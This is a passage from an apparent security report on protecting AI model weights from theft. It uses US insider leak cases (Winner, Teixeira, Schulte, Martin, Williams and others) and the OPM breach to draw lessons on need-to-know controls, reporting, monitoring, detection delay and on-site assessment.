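Most of the security changes made after the Manning and Snowden leaks dealt with discs, drives and system administrators. Reality Winner in 2017 and Jack Teixeira in 2022 and 2023 took Top Secret material out of guarded buildings on paper. Nobody could remove a large model's weights that way, so their method matters less here than how their employers responded. A project to protect weights would depend on the same kinds of logs, supervisors and reporting rules that those employers relied on.

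### One printed report in Georgia

Winner worked for a contractor, Pluribus International, at a government facility in Georgia. She had been there with a Top Secret clearance for less than three months when she leaked. *Criminal Complaint*, by the FBI agent Garrick (2017), sets out the evidence against her without naming the agency (the NSA) or the news outlet (The Intercept).

On May 9, 2017, Winner printed an intelligence report that was about four days old and carried it out of the office. A few days later she mailed it to the outlet. On May 30 the outlet contacted the agency about a forthcoming story and gave it a copy of the report, and the agency told the FBI on June 1. Garrick spoke to her at her home on June 3, and she admitted what she had done. In 2018 a federal judge sentenced her to five years and three months in prison.

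The agency had worked quickly. The copy looked creased, which suggested that someone had printed it and carried it out by hand. An internal audit found that six people had printed the report. The agency then checked their desk computers and found that only Winner had been in email contact with the outlet.

The investigators did excellent work, getting a confession four days after the outlet's call, but they couldn't protect the report because a newsroom already had it. The agency could have found the printing in its records at any time after May 9, but for three weeks nobody had a reason to look.

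The agency was also lucky that the outlet had handed over a copy, that few people had printed the report, and that one of them had emailed the outlet from a work computer. If Winner had read the report on her screen and described it from memory, the agency would have had to start with everyone who had opened it, presumably a much longer list.

The need-to-know rule should have kept Winner from reading the report. She admitted to Garrick that she had no need to know what was in it, yet the system let her open and print it. Garrick doesn't mention anyone checking what she carried out of the building. In RAND's terms she was an OC3 attacker, and one of the easier ones to stop, since she had an ordinary account and no outside help.

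A log can help stop a theft before it is complete if somebody reads it. Winner kept the report for a few days before mailing it, so a supervisor who reviewed print jobs each morning might have caught her in time, provided the supervisor recognized that the report had nothing to do with Winner's work. With weights, there could be much less time to intervene, because someone who copies them onto a connected machine can start sending them elsewhere at once.

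### An IT specialist's access to JWICS

Airman First Class Jack Teixeira maintained computer systems for the 102nd Intelligence Wing at Otis Air National Guard Base in Massachusetts. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) is the main account of how his unit dealt with him. The investigators left his motives and the crime to the Justice Department.

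Teixeira enlisted in September 2019 and received his clearance for Top Secret and compartmented material in June 2021. He needed access to JWICS, the shared Top Secret network, to maintain it, but that access also let him read the intelligence on it, which his work did not require.

The FBI assessed that Teixeira began posting classified information on Discord, a chat platform, as early as February 2022. At first he posted paragraphs he had rewritten. Around January 2023 he began posting photographs of documents with Top Secret markings, including some that gave troop locations in a current war. He reportedly feared being caught transcribing documents at work, so he took them home to photograph.

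The fear was reasonable, because colleagues had already noticed him several times:

1. In July or August 2022, someone saw him viewing intelligence on Top Secret websites and told his supervisor. Nobody wrote it down.
2. On September 15, a colleague saw him reading intelligence again and writing on a sticky note. His superiors told him to shred the note, but nobody checked what was on it or whether he had shredded it. They ordered him to stop taking notes on classified information and to stop research he had no need for, and recorded the incident in a memorandum.
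3. On October 25, he asked very detailed questions at an intelligence briefing and tried to answer others, apparently using Top Secret information. He said the same facts were available from open sources, which the investigators did not believe. He received another order to stop, and his superiors wrote another memorandum.
4. On January 30, 2023, a colleague saw him viewing intelligence once more. This produced a third memorandum, and more senior members of the squadron learned of three of the four incidents. After some discussion, they gave security officials a heavily toned-down version without the memoranda. The officials took no further action.

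The FBI arrested him on April 13, 73 days after the fourth incident.

Teixeira's unit had made it harder to challenge him by encouraging its IT specialists to attend weekly intelligence briefings, so that they would understand why the networks mattered. The Air Force Inspector General judged this practice, known as "know your why," improper because the briefings contained more highly classified information than the staff needed. After months of such briefings, a colleague who saw Teixeira reading intelligence could easily have assumed he was allowed to.

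### Why supervisors kept it in the squadron

The Air Force Inspector General concluded that three people in Teixeira's supervisory chain knew they had to report these incidents to security officials and deliberately did not report them in full. They feared that the officials might "overreact." The U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit following unauthorized disclosure* states that investigators found no evidence that his supervisors knew he was leaking. They seem to have thought he was just a nosy junior airman and to have wanted to protect him from a punishment too harsh for the offense.

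The disciplinary system also pushed supervisors toward informal measures. Many members of the wing were on federal duty, and their commanders had to coordinate any discipline with a squadron at Joint Base Andrews, near Washington, which some witnesses said slowed discipline down. Frontline supervisors could avoid this process by writing a memorandum for the file, so some airmen accumulated memoranda without getting proper attention from commanders or security staff.

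Defense Department and Air Force rules clearly required staff to report possible compromises of compartmented information to the proper security official. The rules for other incidents varied, and some allowed staff to report to a supervisor instead. Several members of the unit honestly believed that telling a supervisor was always enough.

According to the investigators, a full report from any of the three would probably have led security officials to restrict Teixeira's access, shortening the leak by several months. The dates support this, since almost seven months passed between the sticky note and the arrest. But even perfect reporting would not have prevented the leak, because he had begun posting at least five months before the first incident that colleagues noticed.

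An AI lab could easily create the same incentives. If every report about an engineer leads to a lockout and a long investigation, colleagues will keep quiet about anything that looks minor. They would be more willing to report concerns if the usual first step were a short, reversible limit on access to the weights, with no mark on the engineer's record.

### Printers, night shifts and the clearance file

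Nobody monitored printing at the wing, and it had no rules for printed material. The agency that caught Winner at least had records of who had printed what.

There was little supervision at night. When there were no missions, only a three-person crew was in the facility, which was approved for open storage of Top Secret and compartmented material. Teixeira served on one of these crews. They mainly kept the heating and cooling running and answered the phones, but maintenance work could leave one member alone in another part of the building for hours. The Air Force Inspector General found that any of them could have printed large numbers of documents from JWICS without anyone noticing.

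The comparison is uncomfortably close because a data center that holds weights would also run all night with a small crew, some of them there to maintain the cooling.

Teixeira's supervisors also did not know that his background check had turned up some negative information. Investigators for the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency found it, and the officials who decide on clearances weighed it against the rest of his record and approved him. That decision may have been defensible, but the agency did not routinely pass such details to units. The Air Force Inspector General thought the findings could have justified closer monitoring, and that the unit might have acted sooner had it known about them.

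### Access mistaken for need to know

Some staff at the wing believed that anyone with a Top Secret clearance and a JWICS account was allowed to read whatever they found there. This is wrong, but the mistake is understandable because a JWICS user can search for a document and simply open it.

The Air Force Inspector General said that with so much classified information now digital, it is not enough to rely on whoever grants access to judge need to know. Some rules for compartmented information also require readers to acquire only what they need for their jobs. But only a few of the security standards included this requirement, and it still relies on readers' honesty.

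After the leak, the Air Force Inspection Agency held group sessions with 199 full-time and part-time members of the wing. Eighty percent felt their security training was ineffective. They wanted it moved out of the annual training day, when members complete many mandatory items, and replaced with group discussions. Members also described trusting coworkers without checking their access or need to know, following one another through secure doors, leaving classified terminals unlocked and not bothering with badges.

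These people spoke after a scandal had made the unit notorious, and some may have found it convenient to blame the training. Training was also a small part of the problem. Teixeira's superiors had told him at least twice to stop, and the three who held back reports understood their duty. Better training might have helped the staff who were confused about need to know, but it would have done little about supervisors who knew the rule and disliked its consequences.

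In their review of the wing's paperwork, the inspectors rated its intelligence oversight program, which is meant to keep intelligence work within the rules, "in compliance," even though many members of the intelligence group had not completed the program's training and supervisors had not helped staff to report violations. The wing's own inspection data had shown problems since 2020. Its information security program had done nothing meaningful before 2023.

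### Punishments and the Pentagon's review

Teixeira pleaded guilty, and in November 2024 a federal judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison. The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, as many as the Army did after Manning. It relieved the wing commander and permanently removed two other commanders it had already suspended, according to the U.S. Air Force. It also reassigned the intelligence group's mission to other units. Commanders elsewhere will have noticed such heavy penalties.

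Four days after the arrest, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin sent all Department of Defense personnel a memorandum ordering an immediate review of information security procedures (Department of Defense, 2023). ExecutiveGov, a news site about government business, listed measures that officials might take at once, including cutting distribution lists on classified networks, limiting access to some intelligence products, and letting people print from JWICS only by exception.

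Clark (2023), in *Austin directs DOD components to reinforce classified safeguards following security review*, reported the review's results for the Pentagon's news service. A senior official said that a majority of personnel with access to classified information complied with security policies. That offers limited reassurance, because one person who doesn't comply is enough for a leak. The review also drew on questionnaires in which each part of the department assessed itself. It's hard to see how a questionnaire would have exposed the problem in the wing at Otis, whose supervisors were withholding what they knew from their own security office.

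Austin told the department to reinforce its existing policies, make procedures consistent and write new rules where the review had found gaps. The Pentagon also planned an office to oversee the monitoring of users on its networks, according to DefenseScoop, a defense technology news site. It set a deadline of August 28, 2023, for a phased plan to control access to classified data, including electronic checks on which documents each user's credentials could open.

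Those electronic checks are probably the most important idea in the review. They could have stopped both Winner and Teixeira when they tried to open a document, without requiring anyone to report a colleague. But the checks need an up-to-date record of what everyone is working on. Keeping that record would be a major undertaking for a huge shared network, while a weights project with perhaps a few dozen authorized people could fit it on a single page.

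Along with the review, the Pentagon said it would guard against an "overcorrection" that might impede information sharing, the same concern senators had raised after Manning. The department also had a poor record of following through on security recommendations. DoD OIG, the inspector general's office that had audited the NSA's repairs, counted 690 that it had made between 2013 and 2023, of which 185 were still open in May 2023.

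### Cases since the review

Some prosecutions since 2023 are poor tests of these changes. A civilian Air Force employee at US Strategic Command pleaded guilty to conspiring to disclose classified information on a foreign dating platform, but the conspiracy took place in early 2022, according to the Department of Justice's *Air Force Employee Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy*. John Bolton, national security adviser in 2018 and 2019, was sentenced to six months in prison in December 2026 for sending classified information to relatives, according to the Associated Press' *Ex-Trump national security adviser Bolton gets 6 months in prison* (2026). His case has little bearing on how well a guarded facility controls its staff.

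Six cases, including Winner's and Teixeira's, have dates clear enough to compare. The removal dates for the two men facing charges are allegations.

| Person | Legal position | Earliest removal or disclosure | First sign from outside the workplace | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Winner, contractor | Convicted | May 9, 2017 | News outlet's call, May 30, 2017 | June 3, 2017 |
| Jack Teixeira, Air National Guard | Convicted | February 2022 | Documents found online, April 2023 | April 13, 2023 |
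| Asif Rahman, CIA | Convicted | During 2024 | Documents on social media, October 18, 2024 | November 12, 2024 |
| Nathan Laatsch, Defense Intelligence Agency | Pleaded guilty, awaiting sentence | April 2025 | Tip to the FBI, March 2025 | May 29, 2025 |
| Aurelio Perez-Lugones, contractor | Indicted January 2026 | October 2025 | News article, October 31, 2025 | January 8, 2026 |
| Ian Brinksman, CIA contractor | Charged October 2026 | By March 2026 | Online article, March 11, 2026 | October 23, 2026 |

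Rahman had worked for the CIA since 2016. On October 17, 2024, he printed two Top Secret documents about a US ally's planned actions against an adversary. He removed them, photographed them and passed them on, and the next day they were on social media with their markings intact. According to the Department of Justice's *Former CIA Analyst Sentenced to Over Three Years in Prison*, he printed classified documents repeatedly during 2024, some of them restricted to particular compartments, and continued into November. He was sentenced to 37 months in prison. The CIA is not part of the Defense Department, so the 2023 review did not bind it. But a year and a half after Teixeira's arrest, an analyst at another agency could still print Top Secret documents and walk out with them.

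Laatsch's case is the fairest test, because he worked for the Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Defense Department. *Alexandria man pleads guilty in DIA classified documents case* (Belmore, 2026) reports that he was an IT specialist in the agency's Insider Threat Division, where his work included monitoring its systems for conduct like his own. In early 2025 he emailed a friendly foreign government and offered it classified information. That government told the United States, ClearanceJobs reported, and an FBI agent took over the correspondence. Laatsch then copied documents by hand at his desk over about three days and carried out the notes. He left a thumb drive of typed copies in a park, where the FBI collected it, and no foreign government received the material. He pleaded guilty in August 2026 and is due to be sentenced on January 27, 2027.

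The agency's monitoring deserves little credit for this. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Employee Arrested for Attempting to Provide Classified Information* traces the investigation to the tip. Nextgov's *Intelligence agency employee pleads guilty to trying to share classified info* (2025) reported that video from near his desk showed him copying, but the recording dates from after the FBI had begun its operation. ClearanceJobs noted that the camera may have been there specifically to watch him. If he had written to a hostile government, there might have been no tip.

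The case is encouraging in one respect. Laatsch copied documents by hand, and told the supposed foreign official that many took him 40 to 60 minutes each. He may have avoided the printer because of new limits on printing, or because he knew what his own office looked for. Either way, a control had slowed him to about one document an hour, a real improvement on Snowden's 1.5 million documents.

Laatsch also boasted that his colleagues could not easily open a case on him, because they would have to change his permissions and he would notice. He was at least partly wrong, since he did not notice the FBI's investigation, but the weakness he described was real. An organization that monitors its staff needs a separate way to investigate the people who do the monitoring, with records that they can't see.

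*Perez-Lugones and Brinksman.* The accounts of both men come from investigators and do not establish guilt. Perez-Lugones was a system administrator with a desk in a SCIF. In *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41 for Warrants*, the FBI agent Johnson (2026) says that Perez-Lugones had authorized access to classified systems but searched databases on them without authorization, then printed reports or took handwritten notes. According to the Department of Justice's *Maryland Man Indicted on Unlawful Transmission and Retention of Classified National Defense*, he is charged with passing information to a reporter who contributed to at least five articles. If the charges are true, the failure was much the same as at Otis, in that a man given access to run the systems used it to read the intelligence on them.

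The FBI accuses Brinksman, who was a systems developer, of opening at least five reports in a classified CIA database and sharing details with a journalist, according to Gosztola (2026) in *DOJ Accuses CIA Contractor Of Leaking To Anti-Imperialist Substack*. The reports were outside his work duties, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist*. The articles in question ran from March 11 to October 5, 2026, so if the accusation is correct, the leak lasted about seven months. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026) announced his arrest on October 23. A judge later released him before trial over the government's objection, according to Gosztola (2026) in *CIA Contractor Facing Espionage Act Charge Is Out On Bail*.

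Johnson dates the start of the FBI's physical surveillance of Perez-Lugones to December 12, 2025. Yet by Johnson's account he left work with notes from a classified system on January 7, and on January 8 sent the reporter information that appeared in print the next day. Investigators building a criminal case may have to let a suspect carry on for a while to gather evidence. With Laatsch this was fairly safe, because the FBI was receiving the documents. A weights project could not risk letting a suspect continue, so it would need someone with the authority to cut off access immediately, even if doing so spoiled a prosecution.

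Four of the six people in the table worked in IT, as Snowden had. Their cases show that technical staff can have a great deal of access to content they don't need for their jobs. At an AI lab, engineers and administrators would be the people closest to the weights. Prosecuted cases are a skewed sample, however, so these don't show that technical staff leak more often than others.

The 2023 changes may have stopped other leaks. Prosecutions can reveal only a control's failures, because an employee who finds the printer locked and gives up never appears in court. But the later cases show that the reforms did not solve the problem.

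Two more convictions involve buyers abroad. Sergeant Jian Zhao pleaded guilty to conspiring to transfer national defense information (Seck, 2026, *Army sergeant pleads guilty in plot to sell military secrets to China*). Peter Williams, the general manager of a US defense contractor, received an 87-month sentence for selling components of hacking tools to a Russian broker, according to the Department of Justice. The charge against Williams concerned trade secrets rather than classified information, but the components he sold were much more similar to AI weights than a printed report is.

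### What to look for on site

Written rules already prohibited almost everything these people did. The main exception was printing at Otis, where the wing had no rules on printing. An assessor will therefore learn very little from a facility's policies about whether it could stop someone like Teixeira, and should instead watch how people behave and test what the systems allow.

An assessor can start with printing by picking a job from the previous weekend and asking who printed it, why, and whether anyone had looked at the record before the assessor asked. Winner's agency could have answered the first question within days, but only the last question bears on prevention. At a weights facility, the same test should cover every transfer of a large file.

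It is also worth testing need to know live by having an administrator, with management's permission, try to open material unrelated to their job. Ideally the system blocks the attempt. If it doesn't, the assessor should time how long it takes anyone to call, then ask how long it would take to suspend the account and who can order the suspension at night.

Reporting is harder to test because the important evidence is what people didn't report. An assessor can compare supervisors' notes with the security office's files. At Otis in November 2022, this would have turned up two memoranda about Teixeira that the security office had never seen. The assessor should also talk to junior staff without their supervisors present, and ask whom they would tell if a colleague worried them and what happened to the last person somebody reported. If the security office has heard nothing from a large team in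 a year, it is more likely that people are not reporting their concerns than that they have none.

Some visits should be unannounced, and at least one should be at night. The assessor can easily see badges, unlocked screens and people holding secure doors for one another, and a unit will struggle to fake good habits over several visits. The assessor should also watch people leave. FBI agents found a classified report in a lunch box in Perez-Lugones's car, and Laatsch apparently hid notes in his lunch box and socks. Bag searches would not stop everyone, but documents are easy to remove if nobody checks anything at the exit.

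The assessor should separately test whether the security team that runs the monitoring can investigate its own members. The assessor should choose one member and ask for a demonstration that the team can open a case on that person without the person finding out.

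## Martin and the CIA hacking tools: large digital files taken by cleared staff

Like AI weights, a hacking tool is a digital file that someone can copy and use without repeating the research behind it. The units that build these tools also look much like a future weights project, with a small specialist staff working in great secrecy. Two thefts by insiders in this field have left a long public record. Harold Martin, a contractor for the NSA and other agencies, took material home for about two decades until his arrest in 2016. Joshua Schulte, a CIA software developer, copied his unit's archives in 2016 and sent them to WikiLeaks, which published parts of them as Vault 7.

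Hacking tools like these can pass from one group to another. According to Help Net Security's *Coruna*, Google's researchers first saw an iPhone hacking kit in February 2025, when a surveillance company's customer was using it. In July a suspected Russian espionage group was using it on Ukrainian websites, and by December it had turned up on fake Chinese gambling and cryptocurrency sites. *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Trenchant, a division of the US defense contractor L3Harris, built at least part of the kit, but how it got out is still conjecture.

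The comparison is limited because software updates have since fixed most or all of the flaws that the kit exploited, but no update can disable a stolen model.

### Martin's fifty terabytes

Investigators searched Martin's home and car on August 27, 2016, and found six boxes of paper and dozens of computers and storage devices. Many of the classified documents were lying in the open in his home office or in the back seat and trunk of the car, which he parked in his driveway. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant's Motion for a Detention Hearing* (2016) put the digital material at "conservatively, fifty terabytes."

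Fifty terabytes would hold fifty copies of a one-terabyte model, but the figure covers everything digital that investigators seized, and they had not yet worked out how much of it was classified or where it had come from. The prosecutors were also arguing to keep Martin in jail, so they had a reason to cite the largest number available.

Martin pleaded guilty to willfully retaining national defense information, and in July 2019 a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison. He admitted that he had been stealing since the late 1990s, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*. During those years he worked for at least seven companies, each of which placed him in government agencies that required a clearance.

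Martin kept taking documents after Snowden's leaks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2017) lists twenty documents: thirteen from the NSA, five from US Cyber Command, and one each from the CIA and the agency that runs spy satellites. Seven of the twenty date from 2014 or later, and the newest is from August 17, 2016, ten days before his arrest. By then the NSA had spent three years tightening its security in response to Snowden.

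Fortune (2019), citing Politico, reported that the NSA caught Martin through a tip from Kaspersky Lab, a Russian company that the US government considered a security threat. Martin had sent cryptic Twitter messages to Kaspersky researchers, who worked out who he was and alerted the agency. Early accounts had credited closer oversight at the NSA with catching him.

Hours after those messages, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a batch of NSA hacking tools and offered to auction more. Martin's access to those tools helped the FBI get its search warrants, according to Dark Reading's *Ex-NSA Contractor Was a Suspect In Shadow Brokers Leak*. But Reuters' *NSA contractor sentenced to prison for huge theft of classified U.S. data* (2019) reported that officials never found proof he had shared anything. At sentencing, the judge acknowledged that there was no evidence he had intended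 to share anything, according to DW.

It is also uncertain how much of Martin's hoard was usable software. CyberScoop repeated a Washington Post report in which an unnamed official said Martin had compromised more than 75 percent of the tools in the NSA hacking unit's library. The indictment lists a user's guide to one intelligence-gathering tool but no tools, though prosecutors may have preferred not to describe any in open court.

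Several controls should have stopped Martin, including need to know, limits on portable storage and searches at the exit. One document he took concerned operational plans against an enemy of the United States and carried a warning about "absolute" need to know, but he had no part in the operation.

It is much harder to establish whether these controls were absent or defeated. Prosecutors wrote that Martin could "defeat myriad, expensive controls," but the public filings do not name the controls or explain how he got the material out. In a 2007 letter to his coworkers, which investigators found on his devices, Martin wrote that they were missing "most of the basics in security practice." He is not a neutral witness, but he kept marked Top Secret papers in his car for years, so his bags were probably not searched often.

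The public evidence suggests that Martin was an OC3 insider acting alone. He could probably have removed a set of weights if his work had put him near one, since he took digital files repeatedly and was under no time pressure. This is less certain than for Snowden because the filings do not show how much Martin carried out at once.

### The CIA's accredited network

Schulte was a developer in the CIA's Center for Cyber Intelligence, which wrote the agency's hacking tools on a separate development network called DevLAN. For a time, he also administered one of DevLAN's servers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* describes what happened in spring 2016.

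In March, Schulte's managers moved him to a different branch after he had a dispute with another developer. In April he used his administrator rights to regain control of a project he had lost in the move. The center noticed, warned him, and ordered the transfer of administrator rights from the developers to another division. The response was quick and sensible, but Schulte had already opened an administrator session on a server, and it stayed active after he lost his rights. On April 20, after the other developers had left, he used that session to restore his access, copy the archives from the backups and delete hundreds of log files.

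The CIA did not know about the theft until March 7, 2017, when WikiLeaks announced that it had the tools. The agency set up an internal task force, whose findings became public because a redacted excerpt of its report was used as trial evidence. Senator Ron Wyden's office announced in *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report* that Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had obtained the excerpt from the Justice Department.

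The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) estimated that the thief took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. The task force could not narrow the range because DevLAN had no user activity monitoring, which is software that records what each person does on a system. It called the center's daily security practices "woefully lax." Users shared administrator-level passwords, removable media had no effective controls, and old data stayed available to users indefinitely. Most of the sensitive tools were not in compartments.

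DevLAN had these problems even though it was certified and accredited and met every CIA requirement at the time. The agency had been an early leader in monitoring its main office network, but it did not require the same monitoring on "mission systems" such as DevLAN, which individual units ran for their own operations. DevLAN's case gives less reason to hope that a proper approval process would have found the problems in Manning's brigade, which had never applied for accreditation.

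People had also noticed warning signs, as they had with Manning and Teixeira. The task force found that medical staff, human resources, security, counterintelligence and line managers did not always combine what they knew. Regular security reviews of privileged users covered only the main network, so they excluded the center's developers and people with the same powers on mission systems.

Schulte's case took three trials. In March 2020 a jury convicted him of contempt of court and making false statements but could not agree on the espionage and hacking charges, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press explained. A second jury convicted him on those charges in July 2022. A judge later threw out one obstruction charge and upheld the rest, according to Reuters' *Ex-CIA employee's conviction in big secrets leak is largely upheld* (2023). In September 2023 a third jury convicted him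 of child pornography offenses. His 40-year sentence, imposed in February 2024, covers convictions from all three trials, so it is a poor guide to the sentence for a leak alone.

The government says that the theft cost the CIA hundreds of millions of dollars, and a former senior CIA official called it a "digital Pearl Harbor." Axios' *Ex-CIA hacker who leaked secrets to WikiLeaks gets 40 years in prison* (2024) described the leaks as largely inconsequential, since most of the published material was instruction manuals for old tools. Both assessments could be true, because WikiLeaks published much less than it received. The task force believed that WikiLeaks held everything from the center's collaboration site and from a repository of source code. How badly the controls failed depends on how much was taken.

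Most of the controls that should have stopped Schulte were absent. Monitoring might have caught the copying, and effective limits on removable media would have made it harder to take the files home. The center did try to remove his administrator's rights, but he defeated that control. As a privileged user acting alone, he was among the hardest OC3 threats to stop. If the archives had held weights, he would very probably have taken them. Even 180 gigabytes can hold a fairly large model, and he took the files from backups, which a weights project would need to guard as closely as the original.

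### How long the owners took to notice

Detection delay is the time between the first removal of data and when its owner finds out. It is a useful measure of security because it tests how monitoring works in practice. Four thefts of digital files have dates good enough to compare. Zetter's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer* describes the third, by Peter Williams, a manager who sold hacking tools to a Russian broker.

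| Person | Start | Owner learned | How the owner learned | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowden, NSA contractor | July 2012 | June 2013 | His failure to return from leave, and the first news article | About 11 months |
| Schulte, CIA | April 20, 2016 | March 7, 2017 | WikiLeaks' announcement | 321 days |
| Williams, Trenchant | April 2022, when he first approached the buyer | October 2024 | Probably from the FBI | About 30 months |
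| Martin, contractor at several agencies | Late 1990s | August 2016 | Reportedly a tip from Kaspersky Lab | Nearly 20 years |

The owner's monitoring was not the first to detect the theft in any of the four cases. The two thefts discovered soonest came to light because the thieves gave the files to people who wanted to publish them, whereas a foreign intelligence service would keep them secret.

The CIA's task force wrote in October 2017 that if Schulte had taken the files for a hostile state, "we might still be unaware of the loss." It added that the same was true of the vast majority of data on the agency's mission systems. The delays in the table therefore understate how long thefts go undetected, because the table can't include thefts that nobody has discovered.

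An organization can also discover a loss without stopping the leaker. Trenchant made Williams its general manager in the same month it learned of the leak, then had him oversee the employee investigating it. Zetter recounts that Williams signed a contract to sell another tool in June 2025, while the FBI was looking into the thefts, and confessed only when agents confronted him later that summer. If the accusation against Ian Brinksman is correct, the CIA likewise had public evidence of a leak for seven months before anyone stopped it.

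A weights project could measure how quickly it would respond to a theft by having a trusted employee copy a dummy file as large as the real one, without warning the security team. A response that took longer than the copying would be a failure, because by then a thief could have taken the file.

### Whether secrecy and small teams helped

The Center for Cyber Intelligence was a specialist unit inside an intelligence agency, working on its own network, which is roughly what people have in mind when they propose classifying weights. Its importance seems to have led to looser controls than an ordinary CIA office had. The CIA's task force described units that built their own systems outside the central IT department, citing speed and the needs of the mission, and decided for themselves how strictly to police them. The center had put building cyber weapons ahead of securing its own systems. This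 broke no rule, because the agency's requirements exempted it.

Nghia Pho, a developer in the NSA's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, took Top Secret and compartmented material home on paper and in digital form from 2010 until March 2015. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison for Willful Retention* quotes the US attorney as saying that Pho compromised some of the country's "most closely held types of intelligence" and forced the NSA to abandon important initiatives. Pho received 66 months in prison.

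There are two good reasons not to conclude from these cases that small secret units cannot protect their files. First, Martin began taking files long before the reforms of 2011 to 2013, and Pho began before any of them. Schulte's theft came later, but the task force admitted that the CIA had been too slow to install safeguards it already knew it needed. Second, most of the tools Schulte stole were not in compartments, so his case does not test whether compartments work. The task force recommended strict need-to-know rules for such tools and separating both the tools and the people who work on them. It judged the threat to the tools "exceptional," the same word that Executive Order 13526 uses for special access programs.

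Williams's case is a partial check on this argument because his thefts ran from 2022 to 2025. His employer, Trenchant, was a cleared defense contractor, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. Trenchant kept its sensitive code on an air-gapped network (one not connected to the internet), but Williams copied the code to a portable drive without setting off any alerts. This is a warning against relying on isolation alone, though a private company's network for its trade secrets may have had weaker controls than a government compartment would.

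The second reason is that successes leave almost no public record, as with the Pentagon's 2023 changes. But given the CIA's admission about its mission systems, a clean record from a unit without monitoring is very weak evidence that nothing was stolen, since the unit would look the same after a theft.

The best public evidence of successful protection comes from DevLAN. Its "Gold folder" held the final versions of all the center's tools and their source code, and was better protected than the rest. The task force assessed with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have it. WikiLeaks had been releasing older material even though the Gold folder held newer versions that were easier to use. The folder was also several terabytes, which made it harder to export.

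This is encouraging for weights, which are also large and could also be kept in one well-guarded place. But the task force could not separate the effect of the protection from the effect of the size, and its upper estimate of 34 terabytes is easily large enough to include the folder. Prosecutors later described the theft as covering the center's entire tool development archives. Apart from the Gold folder, the main recorded success is that the center noticed Schulte restoring his own privileges, but he still took the files within about two weeks.

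An AI lab's training cluster would be a mission system in the CIA's sense. Its engineers would have good reasons to want exemptions from slow security rules, especially if a rival were about to release a better model. Somebody has to be able to refuse them, but the task force found that no single officer at the CIA had the power to make sure all its systems were secure.

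## The OPM breach and outside intrusion into government systems

The hackers who broke into the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) in 2014, unlike everyone in the cases so far, had no permission to use the systems they took data from. OPM is the US government's human resources agency, and at the time it also oversaw more than two million background checks and clearance investigations a year. The hackers copied background-investigation records covering 21.5 million people, and US officials suspected China.

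OPM did not keep these sensitive records on a classified network. Applicants filled in their forms on a website, and a contractor's investigators exchanged data with the agency through an online portal. Officials who spoke to PBS in June 2015 described the clearance material as classified, yet most of OPM's users needed only a password to log in. The breach is therefore evidence about the security of the clearance system, not about whether SIPRNet or JWICS would keep out a foreign hacker. A project that classified AI weights would depend on the clearance system to vet everyone it gave access to them.

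### Two intruders on one network

The main account of the breach is the House Oversight Committee's *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a 241-page report that the committee's Republican staff wrote after a year's investigation. The dates below come from Krebs on Security (2016), a security news site, and Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016), which both quote the report at length.

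| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2012 | Earliest known access by attackers to OPM's network |
| March 20, 2014 | US-CERT, a Department of Homeland Security team, warns OPM that data is leaving its network |
| May 7, 2014 | A second intruder logs in with a contractor's credentials and installs a backdoor |
| May 27, 2014 | OPM expels the first intruder |
| July to August 2014 | The second intruder copies the background-investigation files |
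| December 2014 | Attackers copy 4.2 million personnel records from an Interior Department data center |
| March 26, 2015 | Attackers begin taking fingerprints |
| April 15, 2015 | OPM finds the first sign of the second intruder |

After the March warning, OPM watched the first intruder for two months to learn what the intruder wanted. In that time, according to ODNI's *Cyber Aware Case Study*, the intruder took manuals that amounted to a map of OPM's systems and their key users. OPM moved to expel the intruder when it saw them install keystroke-recording software on several database administrators' computers. It called the operation the "Big Bang" and believed it had worked.

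OPM had expelled only one of two intruders. The second had entered 20 days before that expulsion, posing as an employee of KeyPoint, the private company that did most of OPM's investigation fieldwork. OPM had learned a good deal about the first intruder by watching it, but this taught the agency nothing about the second. Nobody at OPM noticed the second intruder for 343 days, slightly longer than the CIA took to learn of Schulte's theft. CBS News reported that a contract employee eventually traced the stolen data to an internet address.

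Nobody can say exactly what the attackers took. OPM began logging traffic in and out of its investigations system only in March 2014, and a committee staffer told Nextgov that the country would probably never know what the attackers had touched during a period of about 17 months. In July 2015 officials put the number of records with fingerprints at 1.1 million, but OPM's *Cybersecurity Resource Center* lists 5.6 million.

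OPM counts 19.7 million of the 21.5 million people as applicants. The other 1.8 million were mostly applicants' spouses or partners. Not all the applicants held clearances, because OPM also investigated people for jobs that involve public trust but no classified information.

### The missing second check

Ninety-nine percent of OPM's users could log in with a password alone. Federal agencies had long been required to use multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a smart card, but OPM did not adopt it for remote logins until early 2015. The committee concluded that multifactor authentication would have "precluded continued access" by the second intruder.

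This is probably right about the first login, since a stolen password would have been useless without the card. It is less clear whether a card would stop an intruder who already has a backdoor. The attackers were still taking fingerprints on March 26, 2015, which may have been after the new rule took effect. The committee's main finding was that the breach was preventable, but in a passage that Nextgov quotes, its investigators wrote only that OPM's leaders "could have significantly delayed or mitigated" it.

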